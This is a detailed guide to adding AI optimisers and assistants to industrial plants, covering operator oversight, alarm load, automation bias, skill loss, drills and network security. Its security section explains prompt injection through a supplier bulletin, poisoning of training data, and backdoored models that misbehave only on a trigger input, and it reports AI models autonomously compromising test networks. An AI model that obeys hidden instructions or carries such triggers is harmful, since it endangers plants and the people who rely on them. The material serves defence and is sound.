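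Operators need practice to be able to take over from the AI. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge warned that this skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched the process for years may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual is wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

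Watching is difficult because good automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it. At 84 °C, the reaction produces 792 kW of heat, and a clean jacket needs 82% of its maximum cooling to remove it. Once scale has cut the jacket's performance by a tenth, it needs 92% of its reduced maximum, so the PLC opens the water valve further and the screen still shows 84 °C. The temperature starts to rise only when the loss reaches about 17.5% and the valve is fully open. An operator who could see the share of cooling in use would notice the trend much earlier.

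Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information than a person, the person can't check that decision by repeating it. No operator can confirm in five minutes that the optimiser's choice of 83.2 °C is the most profitable temperature, but the operator can check whether it is safe by comparing the heat produced with the cooling available. Owners should ask operators to judge whether the temperature is safe and give them the readings they need to do so.

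*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument rather than an experiment. Researchers have since tested parts of it, mostly outside control rooms.

### Watching for a rare failure

People are poor at watching for rare events. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, several studies show that people can't sustain efficient attention for hours, and operators of very reliable systems tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found such complacency in experts as well as novices. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

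Operators may therefore become less attentive as the model improves. Suppose an update cuts the optimiser's dangerous set points from ten a year to two, while the share that operators miss rises from 20% to 80%. The number missed then falls only from 2 to 1.6 a year. The update is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the vendor's test results would suggest.

The clinical review *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. A night-shift operator handling a delivery while the optimiser runs fits all three conditions. Telling that operator to pay closer attention is unlikely to help much. An automatic alert when cooling capacity runs low would help more.

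### How many alarms an operator can handle

Automatic checks alert operators through alarms, and an operator can handle only a limited number. Control rooms commonly use two benchmarks for alarm rates, ISA-18.2 (a standard from the International Society of Automation) and EEMUA 191 (a guide from an association of industrial equipment users). Their rates for one operator are similar.

| Load on one operator | Alarms per ten minutes | Alarms per day |
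| --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely to be acceptable | About 1 | About 144 |
| Most an operator can manage | About 2 | About 288 |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 | Does not apply |

The first two rows are long-run averages. ISA-18.2 also recommends that alarm floods take up less than 1% of the time. These are rules of thumb, and an operator who has to walk outside to check each alarm will cope with fewer. Alarm rates in real emergencies can be far higher. HSE's investigation of the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion.

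Suppose a control room already gets 120 alarms a day, which is acceptable, and the owner adds an AI that looks for unusual behaviour in 200 signals. It scores each signal every ten minutes, which makes 28,800 scores a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, it adds about 58 false alarms a day and takes the total to 178, above the acceptable rate. At 1%, it adds 288 false alarms a day, as many as one operator can manage from all sources combined. CISA and its partners warn that erroneous AI alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

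Alerts also come in bursts at the worst times, which the daily average doesn't show. When a cooling pump fails, dozens of signals become unusual at once, so the AI sends most of its alerts just as the conventional alarms are sounding.

Much of this load is avoidable, because under ISA-18.2 an alarm should indicate a condition that needs a timely response from the operator. A prediction that a bearing will fail in 30 days doesn't meet that test and should go to the maintenance planner. The owner can set a limit for the remaining alerts, for example 20 a day, and require the vendor to tune the model to meet it. The model will then miss some faults, so the owner should check how many before accepting the setting.

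AI can also reduce the number of alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, ran one of the few control-room experiments, using a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most of the 92 participants were chemical engineering students, and the mean age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. The first had a basic alarm system, the second also had alarm prioritisation, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected faults early and gave a shortened procedure for each.

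In two simpler faults, involving a tank's pressure and its nitrogen supply, the AI group reacted and recovered faster and set off fewer alarms than the group with the same screens but no AI. In the hardest scenario, participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating during an alarm flood. The AI made no significant difference to the error rate in that scenario, but alarm prioritisation reduced it compared with the basic system.

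The analysis included only 21 to 23 people per group, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit from the AI. Amazu and colleagues also made dozens of comparisons, so the benefit of prioritisation in the flood could be partly luck. Still, an owner with a badly organised alarm system should probably fix that before buying an AI assistant. The three scenarios involved faults in the plant rather than in the AI, so the experiment didn't test what operators do when the AI's advice is wrong.

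### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: users overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice.

*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) measured the second form. Participants searched for a target while a headset displayed cues, about one in seven of which were wrong. Without a cue, people made errors about 30% of the time. With a wrong cue, the error rate rose to 60% when the cue was an icon and to about 92% when it marked a location. People who saw the icon took longer and seem to have examined the object more carefully.

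Miss rates this high would make human approval a weak safeguard. In the reactor example, the alarm and the operator's response to it reduced the risk tenfold because they failed only 1 time in 10. If operators who approved the optimiser's set points missed 60% of the dangerous ones, their approval would reduce the risk by a factor of only 1.7. If they missed 92%, their approval would hardly reduce it at all. These rates come from a visual search task in a laboratory, so they aren't estimates for a real plant. But an owner who hasn't measured the effect of human approval has no basis for assuming that it reduces the risk tenfold.

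The size of automation bias among working operators is uncertain. A review of explainable-AI research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work like their own, which included all four that found no bias. The effects of time pressure and experience are also unclear, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology.

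Operators know their plant and may be hurt if it fails, so they probably check more carefully than online volunteers. But no short experiment can reproduce the effect of three years in which the AI was nearly always right. *Understanding Is Key* gives some idea of this effect. It found that working railway signallers who understood their automation better and had more faith in it intervened less often. That may have been right if the automation was doing well, but it also means that training operators in how the AI works won't necessarily make them more vigilant.

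Even an unbiased operator can't catch an error if the temperature on the screen comes from the same faulty sensor that the optimiser uses. CISA and its partners suggest training operators to check AI output against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. At the reactor, the screen could show the reading from a second temperature sensor and the flow of cooling water beside every recommendation, so that operators can check it in a few seconds.

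### Do explanations help?

CISA and its partners advise operators to ask for AI output that documents how the system reached its decision. But in the same document they call it "an open question" whether explanation techniques are adequate for OT, and the research so far supports that caution.

Many tools explain a prediction by scoring how much each input contributed to it. For the optimiser, the explanation might be "feed rate 41%, water temperature 27%, purity 12%". *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) concludes that data scientists can interpret such scores but factory operators can rarely act on them. A more useful message would give the operator an assumption to test on a gauge, such as "The model assumes full cooling. Check that water flow is above 40 cubic metres an hour before accepting."

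*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes experiments in which factory workers inspecting products and radiologists reading chest X-rays made better decisions when the AI marked the suspicious area of the image than when it gave only a score. The inspectors could check the marked area for a defect themselves.

Explanations can also make a wrong decision more convincing. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants watched drones that explained their actions. They understood 62.5% of the mission's status correctly when the drone had acted correctly, but only 23% when it had made a mistake. Five experts also accepted the wrong action and believed the drone had found a person who wasn't there. The paper concludes that explanations made automation bias worse. However, the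 drones explained both their right and wrong decisions, so these figures are better evidence that people believe false explanations than that they would do better without explanations.

Making people think before they see an AI's answer may work better than explaining the answer afterwards. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared explanations with designs that, for instance, asked people to make their own decision first. Those designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. An owner who chooses a system by asking operators which screen they prefer could therefore pick the one that leaves them most likely to follow wrong advice.

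The better test is to give operators a mix of right and wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and count how many of each they accept. If operators accept more of both kinds equally when given explanations, the explanations have made them more confident but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

### Time and permission to refuse

The optimiser produces a set point every five minutes, or 288 a day. If an operator had to approve each one and a proper check took two minutes, the checks would take 9.6 hours a day. The operator would soon approve them by reflex. Checking one recommendation an hour would take only 48 minutes a day. If the process can't wait an hour, it is more honest to treat the optimiser as active AI and protect the reactor with enforced limits than to count reflexive approvals as human oversight.

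Operators must also be able to reject an AI's suggestion as easily as they can accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A control screen should therefore let operators accept or reject a suggestion with one press, and let them leave any written explanation until the process is stable.

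Managers can undo this design without meaning to. If they ask for a reason every time an operator rejects the AI's advice and production falls, but never when an operator accepts bad advice, accepting becomes safer for the operator's career. Managers can avoid this by reviewing a sample of both kinds of decision. They can also learn from frequent rejections, which may mean that the model has drifted or that operators don't understand what it is for.

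### Skill loss

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes skill loss as a vicious cycle in which people who rely on automation gradually lose the ability to take over from it. More automation improves routine work but makes people worse at monitoring and at responding to failures. CISA and its partners likewise warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

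The best measurements of skill loss come from other kinds of work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites two of the main studies. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled earlier experiments on people who had learned a skill and then not used it. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, which would put a typical person level with the bottom 8% at the end of training. Performance fell more on mental tasks and tasks that required accuracy, both common in control rooms, than on physical ones.

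The other study, *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, kept to the flight path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The researchers did not assign pilots to routes at random, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results. No comparable study seems to have followed control-room operators through several years of working with AI.

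Bainbridge noted that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have that background. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, whose users may never learn the skills they would need to take over. Operators hired after the optimiser goes into service should therefore first learn to run the reactor without it.

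### Could the plant run by hand for two days?

The most widely quoted recent figure on manual operation comes from a survey of industrial security by SANS (2026), a company that sells cybersecurity training. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, without centralised SCADA or DCS control. 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% didn't know. The remaining 11% presumably included respondents whose plants couldn't do it at all.

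SANS also surveyed senior security executives. All who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The results of the two surveys contrast sharply but aren't directly comparable. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the surveys asked different questions and that SANS doesn't say how many executives responded. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey.

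The 15% is a self-assessment by people who work in industrial security, many of whom may never have operated the process. Some of the 40% may work at plants whose operators know the answer. SANS has found much higher figures with different questions. In its survey of water and wastewater facilities, 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without SCADA or DCS. In its general survey in 2023, 56% of organisations had exercised a plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. Neither question set a 48-hour minimum, so the gap between these figures and the 15% doesn't show that manual capacity has fallen.

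The SANS question also describes a worse failure than losing an AI. If the optimiser fails, the PLC can still hold the reactor at 80 °C, and the operators only have to choose set points. If the plant loses its whole central control system, it needs many more people to read local gauges and turn valves around the clock. An owner needs to know separately whether the plant can cope with each failure, because a crew that is used to choosing its own set points may still be unable to run the valves by hand for two days.

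The survey's other results may explain why so many respondents didn't know. Only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them, according to Hinton. The executives said enterprise IT staff must attend 83% of their incident exercises, while plant managers and front-line operators must attend 58%. In the main survey, 68% said losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk, so a retirement could reduce such a plant's ability to run manually more than a new AI system.

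### Procedures, manual running and drills

CISA and its partners recommend clear written procedures for AI-related operations, interventions and incidents. For the optimiser, one page in the control room could list which readings to compare with its output, how much the two may differ, how to switch it off, which set point to use afterwards and whom to call. Operators should be able to switch the optimiser off without calling anyone first.

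Crews keep the procedure usable by practising it. The practice intervals below are starting points for the reactor rather than requirements from a standard, and the owner should shorten them if crews do badly.

| Practice | Interval | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the AI's temperature reading with a separate sensor | Every shift | The difference between them |
| Choose set points without the AI while the PLC controls the valve | One shift per crew each month | Output, temperature and operator errors |
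| Work the water valve by hand in a simulator | Every three months | Whether the crew keeps the reactor below its trip limit |
| Judge a mix of good and bad recommendations in a simulator | Every six months | How many of each kind the operators accept |
| Rehearse losing the AI and central control together | Every year | How long the crew could continue, and how many people it would need |

Manual running may cost less than managers expect. If five crews each work one 12-hour shift a month without the optimiser, it is off for 5 of about 60 shifts, or 8% of the time. If the optimiser saves $100,000 a year, the plant would forgo about $8,000 of that. In return, it gets fresh data at 80 °C, which is needed to retrain the model, and a regular comparison between AI and manual operation.

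A crew learning to control the reactor's water valve by hand could cause the runaway it is training to prevent, so it needs a simulator or a process that is safe to disturb. The simulator should include faults that the AI handles badly, such as a fouled jacket, because a crew that has only practised switching the AI off in normal conditions will be unprepared for the conditions in which it is most likely to have to take over. Discussion exercises are a cheap supplement. SANS recommends an exercise for control-system incidents every quarter, with engineers involved in its design.

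The simulator results should affect what the AI is allowed to do. If operators reject 19 of 20 dangerous recommendations within the five minutes they would have at the reactor, the owner has some evidence that their approval is a real safeguard, though operators who know what is being tested will be more alert than they would be on an ordinary night shift. If they reject only eight, the owner should give their approval no credit in the risk calculation and either narrow the operating limits or return the AI to a job where staff have hours to catch a wrong answer.

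## Securing data, suppliers and connections

Drills prepare operators for an AI's accidental errors, but an intruder can also cause errors deliberately or change the readings that operators use to check the AI. In 2026, attackers altered the data on control-room displays at some American sites, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The owner therefore has to protect the AI, the data it learns from and every connection it needs.

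### What AI adds to a plant's exposure

Even a reactor without AI is open to attack through an operator's screen, an engineer's laptop or a forgotten modem. The optimiser could give an intruder five more things to use:

- a path that carries plant data out, possibly to a supplier's cloud
- a path that carries commands in, because the optimiser is active AI
- a store of engineering and process data in one place
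- a model that someone can corrupt without touching the PLC
- a supplier whose staff can log in from elsewhere

A maintenance model that works on exported data adds less, because it has no command path.

CISA and its partners warn that gathering operational data in one place helps attackers plan damage to particular equipment. They want owners to prioritise protecting engineering data, such as network diagrams, control logic and safety documents, which stays useful for years. A temperature reading normally loses its value much sooner, but a model trained on such readings may retain them in statistical form. Someone who copied the optimiser's model might learn how the owner runs the reactor, which could be a trade secret.

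Staff can also create a second store of sensitive data by accident. Help Net Security reports that the security company Kaspersky believes industrial firms are feeding their OT problems to public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. Kaspersky sells protection, so it has a commercial interest in this prediction, but a rule against pasting control logic into a public chatbot takes little effort.

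### The attacks on American water systems

Since at least March, CISA and other US agencies have tracked a group that they believe is linked to Iran and that connects to exposed PLCs using the manufacturer's own configuration software. These are the year's best-documented attacks on industrial controllers, and they required neither AI nor a software flaw. CISA (2026) and its partners updated their advisory on PLC attacks in the government, water and energy sectors on 22 July.

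Attacks on waterworks followed within days. From 27 July, utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities had flooding or a loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. One intrusion disabled controllers at more than 30 Minnesota water systems, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*. CISA (2026) said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

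CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, many of them poorly defended, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. CISA's count is less than one in a thousand of these systems, but it covers only the activity CISA observed.

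The attackers most commonly reached PLCs through cellular modems wired directly to them. CISA warned that operators, vendors or integrators may have fitted such modems without documenting them, and that routine scans may miss them. AI suppliers often want the same kind of connection, and a supplier who adds a modem to collect vibration data could create the same opening. An owner who is adding AI should therefore inspect the control cabinets as well as the network diagram.

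The FBI and EPA also noticed that third parties had set up similar networks for several victims, which may let an attacker who breaks into one use the same method on the others. A supplier that, for convenience, installs the same AI server with the same remote access at 40 plants would create the same risk.

Their advice includes a cheap physical defence, the key switch on many PLCs, which blocks program changes when it is in the "run" position. The optimiser can usually still send set points with the switch in this position, so the limits inside the PLC are still needed. An AI that rewrites control logic (step 4 of the ladder of authority) would need the switch left in a position that allows program changes, so the plant would lose this protection for as long as the AI had that authority.

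The harm to a utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation, so drills that prepare a crew for losing the AI also help against intruders.

### How someone can corrupt the AI itself

CISA and its partners say ordinary protections such as access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems. An intruder who has the optimiser's password can attack the system without knowing any machine learning. AI systems are also open to three kinds of attack that would not work on a simple PLC program.

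Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that it learns something false. Suppose someone removed from the historian every batch in which the reactor nearly ran away. The remaining records would all be true and would pass a check for impossible values, but a model trained on them would not learn that high temperatures are dangerous. Frequent retraining gives an intruder more chances to do this. The owner can compare the historian with a record kept elsewhere, such as the laboratory's list of batches, and test each new version of the model on data that nobody can alter through the plant network.

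Honest mistakes can do the same damage, as when the data historian never recorded the backup pump. Checking data quality is therefore useful even if nobody attacks the plant.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell the two apart. An AI maintenance assistant asked to summarise a supplier's bulletin may instead follow an instruction hidden in it. The altered source in the CSIRO grid scenario could work this way. Filters catch some of these instructions but may miss others.

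The harm an AI assistant can do depends mostly on its permissions. An assistant that can only read documents may give bad advice, while one that can book crews and reschedule production may cancel an inspection. The owner can restrict the documents the assistant reads, require a person to approve its actions, and deny it access to the control system.

In a model supply-chain compromise, someone tampers with the model, or with the software that runs it, before it reaches the plant. Suppliers often build on models and software libraries from other companies, so the plant's owner may never have heard of the source. A tampered model can behave normally in every test and misbehave only on a particular input. Testing is a weak defence because the owner doesn't know which input to try.

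A digital signature proves that the model file came from the supplier and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. If an intruder corrupted the model on the supplier's computers before it was signed, the signature would still be valid. The PLC's limits and the SIS are more useful against such a model, because they restrict a dangerous set point whatever caused it.

### Three ways to connect the AI

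The owner's choice of where to run the AI largely decides which of these attacks can reach the process.

| Architecture | Performance | Updating | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI in the cloud with two-way access | Ample computing power, but dependent on the internet link | Easiest for the supplier, who may change the model before the plant has tested it | An intruder at the supplier may be able to send commands to the plant |
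| AI outside the plant, fed by one-way data transfer | Ample computing power, but a person must bring each answer back | Easy, because nothing inside the plant changes | No network path in, but exported data may leak and false advice may still reach staff |
| AI on site | Fast and independent of the internet, but limited by local hardware | Slowest, because the owner must test and install each version | Data can stay in the plant, but the AI server is a new target inside it |

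The optimiser can tolerate brief losses of connection, the usual objection to the cloud, as long as the fallback works. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, so an optimiser that saves $100,000 a year would lose about $100 in savings. Delay is also harmless when the optimiser sends a new set point only every five minutes.

The stronger objection to two-way cloud access is that it makes the plant's security depend on the supplier's. Google's cooling AI ran in the cloud and sent settings back to its data centres, but Google owned both the cloud and the data centres. A chemical company that buys the same design from a supplier depends on passwords, staff and software that it can't inspect. Two-way access may be acceptable for a warehouse's ventilation, but the benefits don't seem to justify the risk for the reactor.

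One-way transfer lets data leave the plant without giving commands a path in through the same connection. The strictest form, a data diode, uses a light source on the plant's side to send data through an optical fibre to a receiver outside, with no hardware for sending anything back. The receiver therefore can't request a lost message again. Engineers can number the messages so that the AI detects gaps and doesn't treat an old reading as current.

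The "push-based" designs that CISA and its partners prefer are not always strictly one-way, so owners should ask suppliers what "push-based" means in their products. If the plant sends data over an ordinary internet connection, replies can return along it, and a malicious reply might do harm by exploiting a flaw in the plant's software. Push-based software makes this harder but doesn't physically prevent it, as a data diode does.

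One-way transfer suits the generators, because a forecast of a failure in 30 days can appear on an office screen and a planner can book the crew by phone. It doesn't suit the optimiser, because an operator would have to type in 288 set points a day.

The optimiser should run on site, and its computing needs are modest. If the reactor had 500 sensors that each recorded an eight-byte value every second, three years of readings would take up about 380 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. An intruder could steal that disk, so the owner needs to encrypt it.

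On-site AI is often less isolated than advertised. The supplier may want remote access for support, or the software may contact a licence server every week. CISA and its partners say new connections should go through the plant's existing buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone, or through a jump host, a controlled computer that every outside user must log in to first.

An owner can also combine the designs by exporting data one way, training the model in the cloud and running the finished version on site. This gives the supplier plenty of computing power for training, and the model can run at the plant without the internet. Bringing in each new version is the difficult step, because a tampered model could enter the plant in that file. Someone has to check the file's signature, scan it and test the model before the optimiser uses it.

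### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for industrial control system security, gives owners a way to plan these connections. Engineers divide the plant into zones, groups of equipment with the same security needs. They then define the communication channels between zones, called conduits, and decide what may pass through each. The standard calls for separating safety equipment from the rest, and for doing the same with wireless devices and anything connected through an outside network.

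For the reactor, the conduits might be these:

| From | To | What may pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor controls | Copy of the historian | Readings, outward only |
| Copy of the historian | Optimiser | Readings |
| Optimiser | Reactor controls | One set point every five minutes, to one PLC |
| Supplier | Optimiser | Signed updates, through a jump host that the owner opens for each visit |
| SIS | Operators' screens | Status, outward only |

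The firewalls block everything else. An intruder who took over the optimiser could still send the reactor a bad set point, which the PLC would limit, but couldn't reprogram the PLC or reach the SIS.

The separate zone for the SIS matters because the layer-of-protection calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. An intruder who can reach the optimiser, the alarm and the SIS through one network can defeat all three at once. If such an intrusion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it would add 0.001 runaways a year, ten times what the owner tolerates. If the intruder could not reach the SIS, it would still fail only 1 time in 1,000, and the same intrusion would add one runaway in a million years. Nobody can measure the chance of an intrusion this precisely, so the figures are useful for comparing layouts rather than predicting accidents.

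Engineers also give each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, level 2 against attackers with simple means, level 3 against skilled attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources. SILs use the same numbers, but the two scales are unrelated, so a product rated level 3 on one may be untested on the other.

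Zones control who can communicate with the AI, but they don't check whether its outputs are correct. If poisoned data leads the optimiser to choose 82 °C when the jacket is fouled, the set point will still pass through the correct conduit in the correct format, so the checker must catch the error.

The draft of NIST's next guide, SP 800-82r4, focuses its architecture advice on protecting system management functions and applying zero trust principles, and adds new material on governance. Management functions are the tools that change other equipment, for example by resetting passwords, loading PLC programs or updating firmware. Protecting them would have mattered in the water attacks, where intruders used legitimate configuration software. An AI server should therefore never run on the same computer as these tools or use the same account.

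Under zero trust, a system doesn't give a device or user access just because it is already on the plant network. It checks each request and grants only the access needed. For example, the optimiser's account could be allowed to write one value to one PLC and nothing else. Many old PLCs can't check who is sending a command, so the owner has to put a gateway in front of them to do it. If the gateway fails, it must not lock operators out in an emergency. In April 2026, CISA and the US departments of War and Energy issued guidance on zero trust for OT that covers these limits, including old equipment and safety requirements.

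### What to put in the supplier's contract

An owner can only design zones around AI it knows about. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. They recommend six contract terms, which an owner could also add when renewing a contract for existing equipment.

First, the supplier should disclose exactly which AI features a product has and what they do. Because "AI" is a broad term, the owner should also ask whether each feature can change a control setting, make an outside connection or learn from plant data.

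A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a product. When someone finds a flaw in a program library, the product's owner can search the list for that library instead of waiting to hear from the supplier. The agencies also want suppliers to explain where their AI models come from and where they are hosted. They have to request this separately because the minimum contents of an SBOM are the same for AI as for any other software. An SBOM that meets the minimum could therefore leave out who trained the model and on what data.

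Limits on data use should cover where the supplier stores plant data, how the data is sent and encrypted, and whether the supplier may train on it. The training clause needs care because deleting the files at the end of a contract doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. The owner should settle in advance who keeps the trained model and whether the supplier can sell it to one of the owner's competitors. The agencies add that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government's orders even when they conflict with the owner's interests.

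The fourth term should require the supplier to tell customers when it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as the agencies want. Suppliers already announce security flaws, but a model can give dangerous advice even when it has no security flaw. If another plant's optimiser overheated a reactor after a catalyst change, this owner would want to know that week. The agencies don't set a deadline, so the contract should set one, perhaps 24 hours for active AI and a few days for advisory AI.

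Owners should also ask whether the product works on site or without constant access to the internet. If the supplier says yes, engineers can easily test this by disconnecting the product from the internet for a few weeks during the acceptance trial and seeing what stops. A shorter test might miss a licence that the software renews online once a month.

Finally, the operator should control when AI features are on. The contract should say that switching off the AI doesn't disable the rest of the product or end the supplier's support, and that an update can't switch the AI back on. Otherwise, a routine update could suddenly give a device new authority.

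When the AI runs in the cloud, the agencies also want the contract to divide responsibility for access control, incident response and audits between the owner and the provider.

A large refinery can insist on all these terms, but a small waterworks may get only the supplier's standard contract. It could buy jointly with other utilities or choose a simpler product without AI. If it can get only two terms, the right to switch the AI off and operation without the internet are probably the most useful, because staff can test both themselves. The other terms depend more on the supplier's honesty, and a contract can't prevent an attack, though it lets the owner claim damages afterwards.

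### Attackers with AI of their own

On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had used autonomous AI tools against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The tools automate every step from the first scan to the theft of data, and can combine several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator control.

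The FBI named no victims in its warning about AI attacks on governments. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). In the same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some on critical infrastructure, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Neither agency gave a count, so owners can't tell from these statements how often such attacks reach industrial equipment.

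The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on a simulated company network that it built with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience.

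AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real plant with alert staff should be harder to attack, but many plants have nobody watching the network at night.

In May, AISI reported that Claude Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in about 3 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. Researchers have also begun to measure what AI can do with industrial controllers, using benchmarks such as PLCBench (August 2026).

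Owners have often relied on the obscurity of their equipment to protect it, since few criminals know how a 20-year-old PLC works. AI makes that knowledge easier to get. But an attacker who wants to damage a reactor rather than stop it still needs to understand that particular process, which is another reason to guard the engineering data.

The FBI wants organisations to automate basic containment, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, and to let staff review it afterwards. In a plant, software can safely cut off the optimiser or the supplier's connection within seconds if the fallback works. But cutting the link between the PLC and the operators' screens could leave the crew unable to see the process in the middle of a reaction. The owner should decide in advance which connections software may cut and which need a person's decision, and record this in the incident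 plan.

The FBI also wants companies to replace permanent machine credentials, such as a password in the optimiser's software that never changes. An intruder who finds it can use it for years. Encryption may need replacing too. Skinner mentions a warning that advances in AI could threaten existing encryption standards. The warning led large technology companies to urge a faster move to stronger protection. A gateway bought today may stay in service for 15 years, so the owner should check that its encryption can be upgraded.

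### Patching against uptime

Defenders can use the same AI that attackers use to find flaws. When AISI used several models to test its own live systems, the models found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had known about, and AISI fixed them. The models' analysis of source code produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise, so engineers had to pick out the real problems.

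Defenders have more vulnerabilities to fix. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Experts told the newspaper that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems.

November also brought a series of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. They wrote that racing to patch flaws found by AI before hackers can use them can itself cause glitches. The US government said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that criminals caused them. The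 report is at best suggestive evidence that rushed patches cause outages, because the reporters did not trace each outage to one. The outages also affected email, banking and air travel rather than industrial plants. A similar failure could be harder to recover from in a plant, which often can't restart a server as those organisations usually can.

An invented example shows what the owner has to weigh. Suppose a control server has a newly announced flaw. An intrusion would cost $2 million, and a patch that stops the plant would cost $400,000. An untested patch has a 3% chance of stopping the plant, and testing reduces this to 0.5%. The chance that an intruder uses the flaw within a month is 1% if the server is reachable from the internet, and 0.1% if it sits behind a well-guarded gateway. The expected costs are then:

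| | Reachable from the internet | Behind a gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install the patch today, untested | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Test for a week, then install | $7,000 | $2,500 |
| Test for a month, then install | $22,000 | $4,000 |

A quick test is cheapest in both cases. If attackers using AI made an intrusion five times as likely, a week's test on the exposed server would cost $27,000, so installing the patch untested would become the cheapest choice. Behind the gateway, a week's test would cost $4,500 and still be the best option, so the gateway's main benefit here is that it allows time to test the patch.

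These sums leave out injuries, which the owner should handle through the minimum requirements. A control server that anyone can reach from the internet fails those requirements, whatever the sums show, and the owner should disconnect it before discussing patches. Claroty, which sells security for industrial systems, says few plants can tolerate long stoppages for patching, so other protective measures become more important. If the manufacturer no longer issues patches, the owner can only isolate or replace the equipment.

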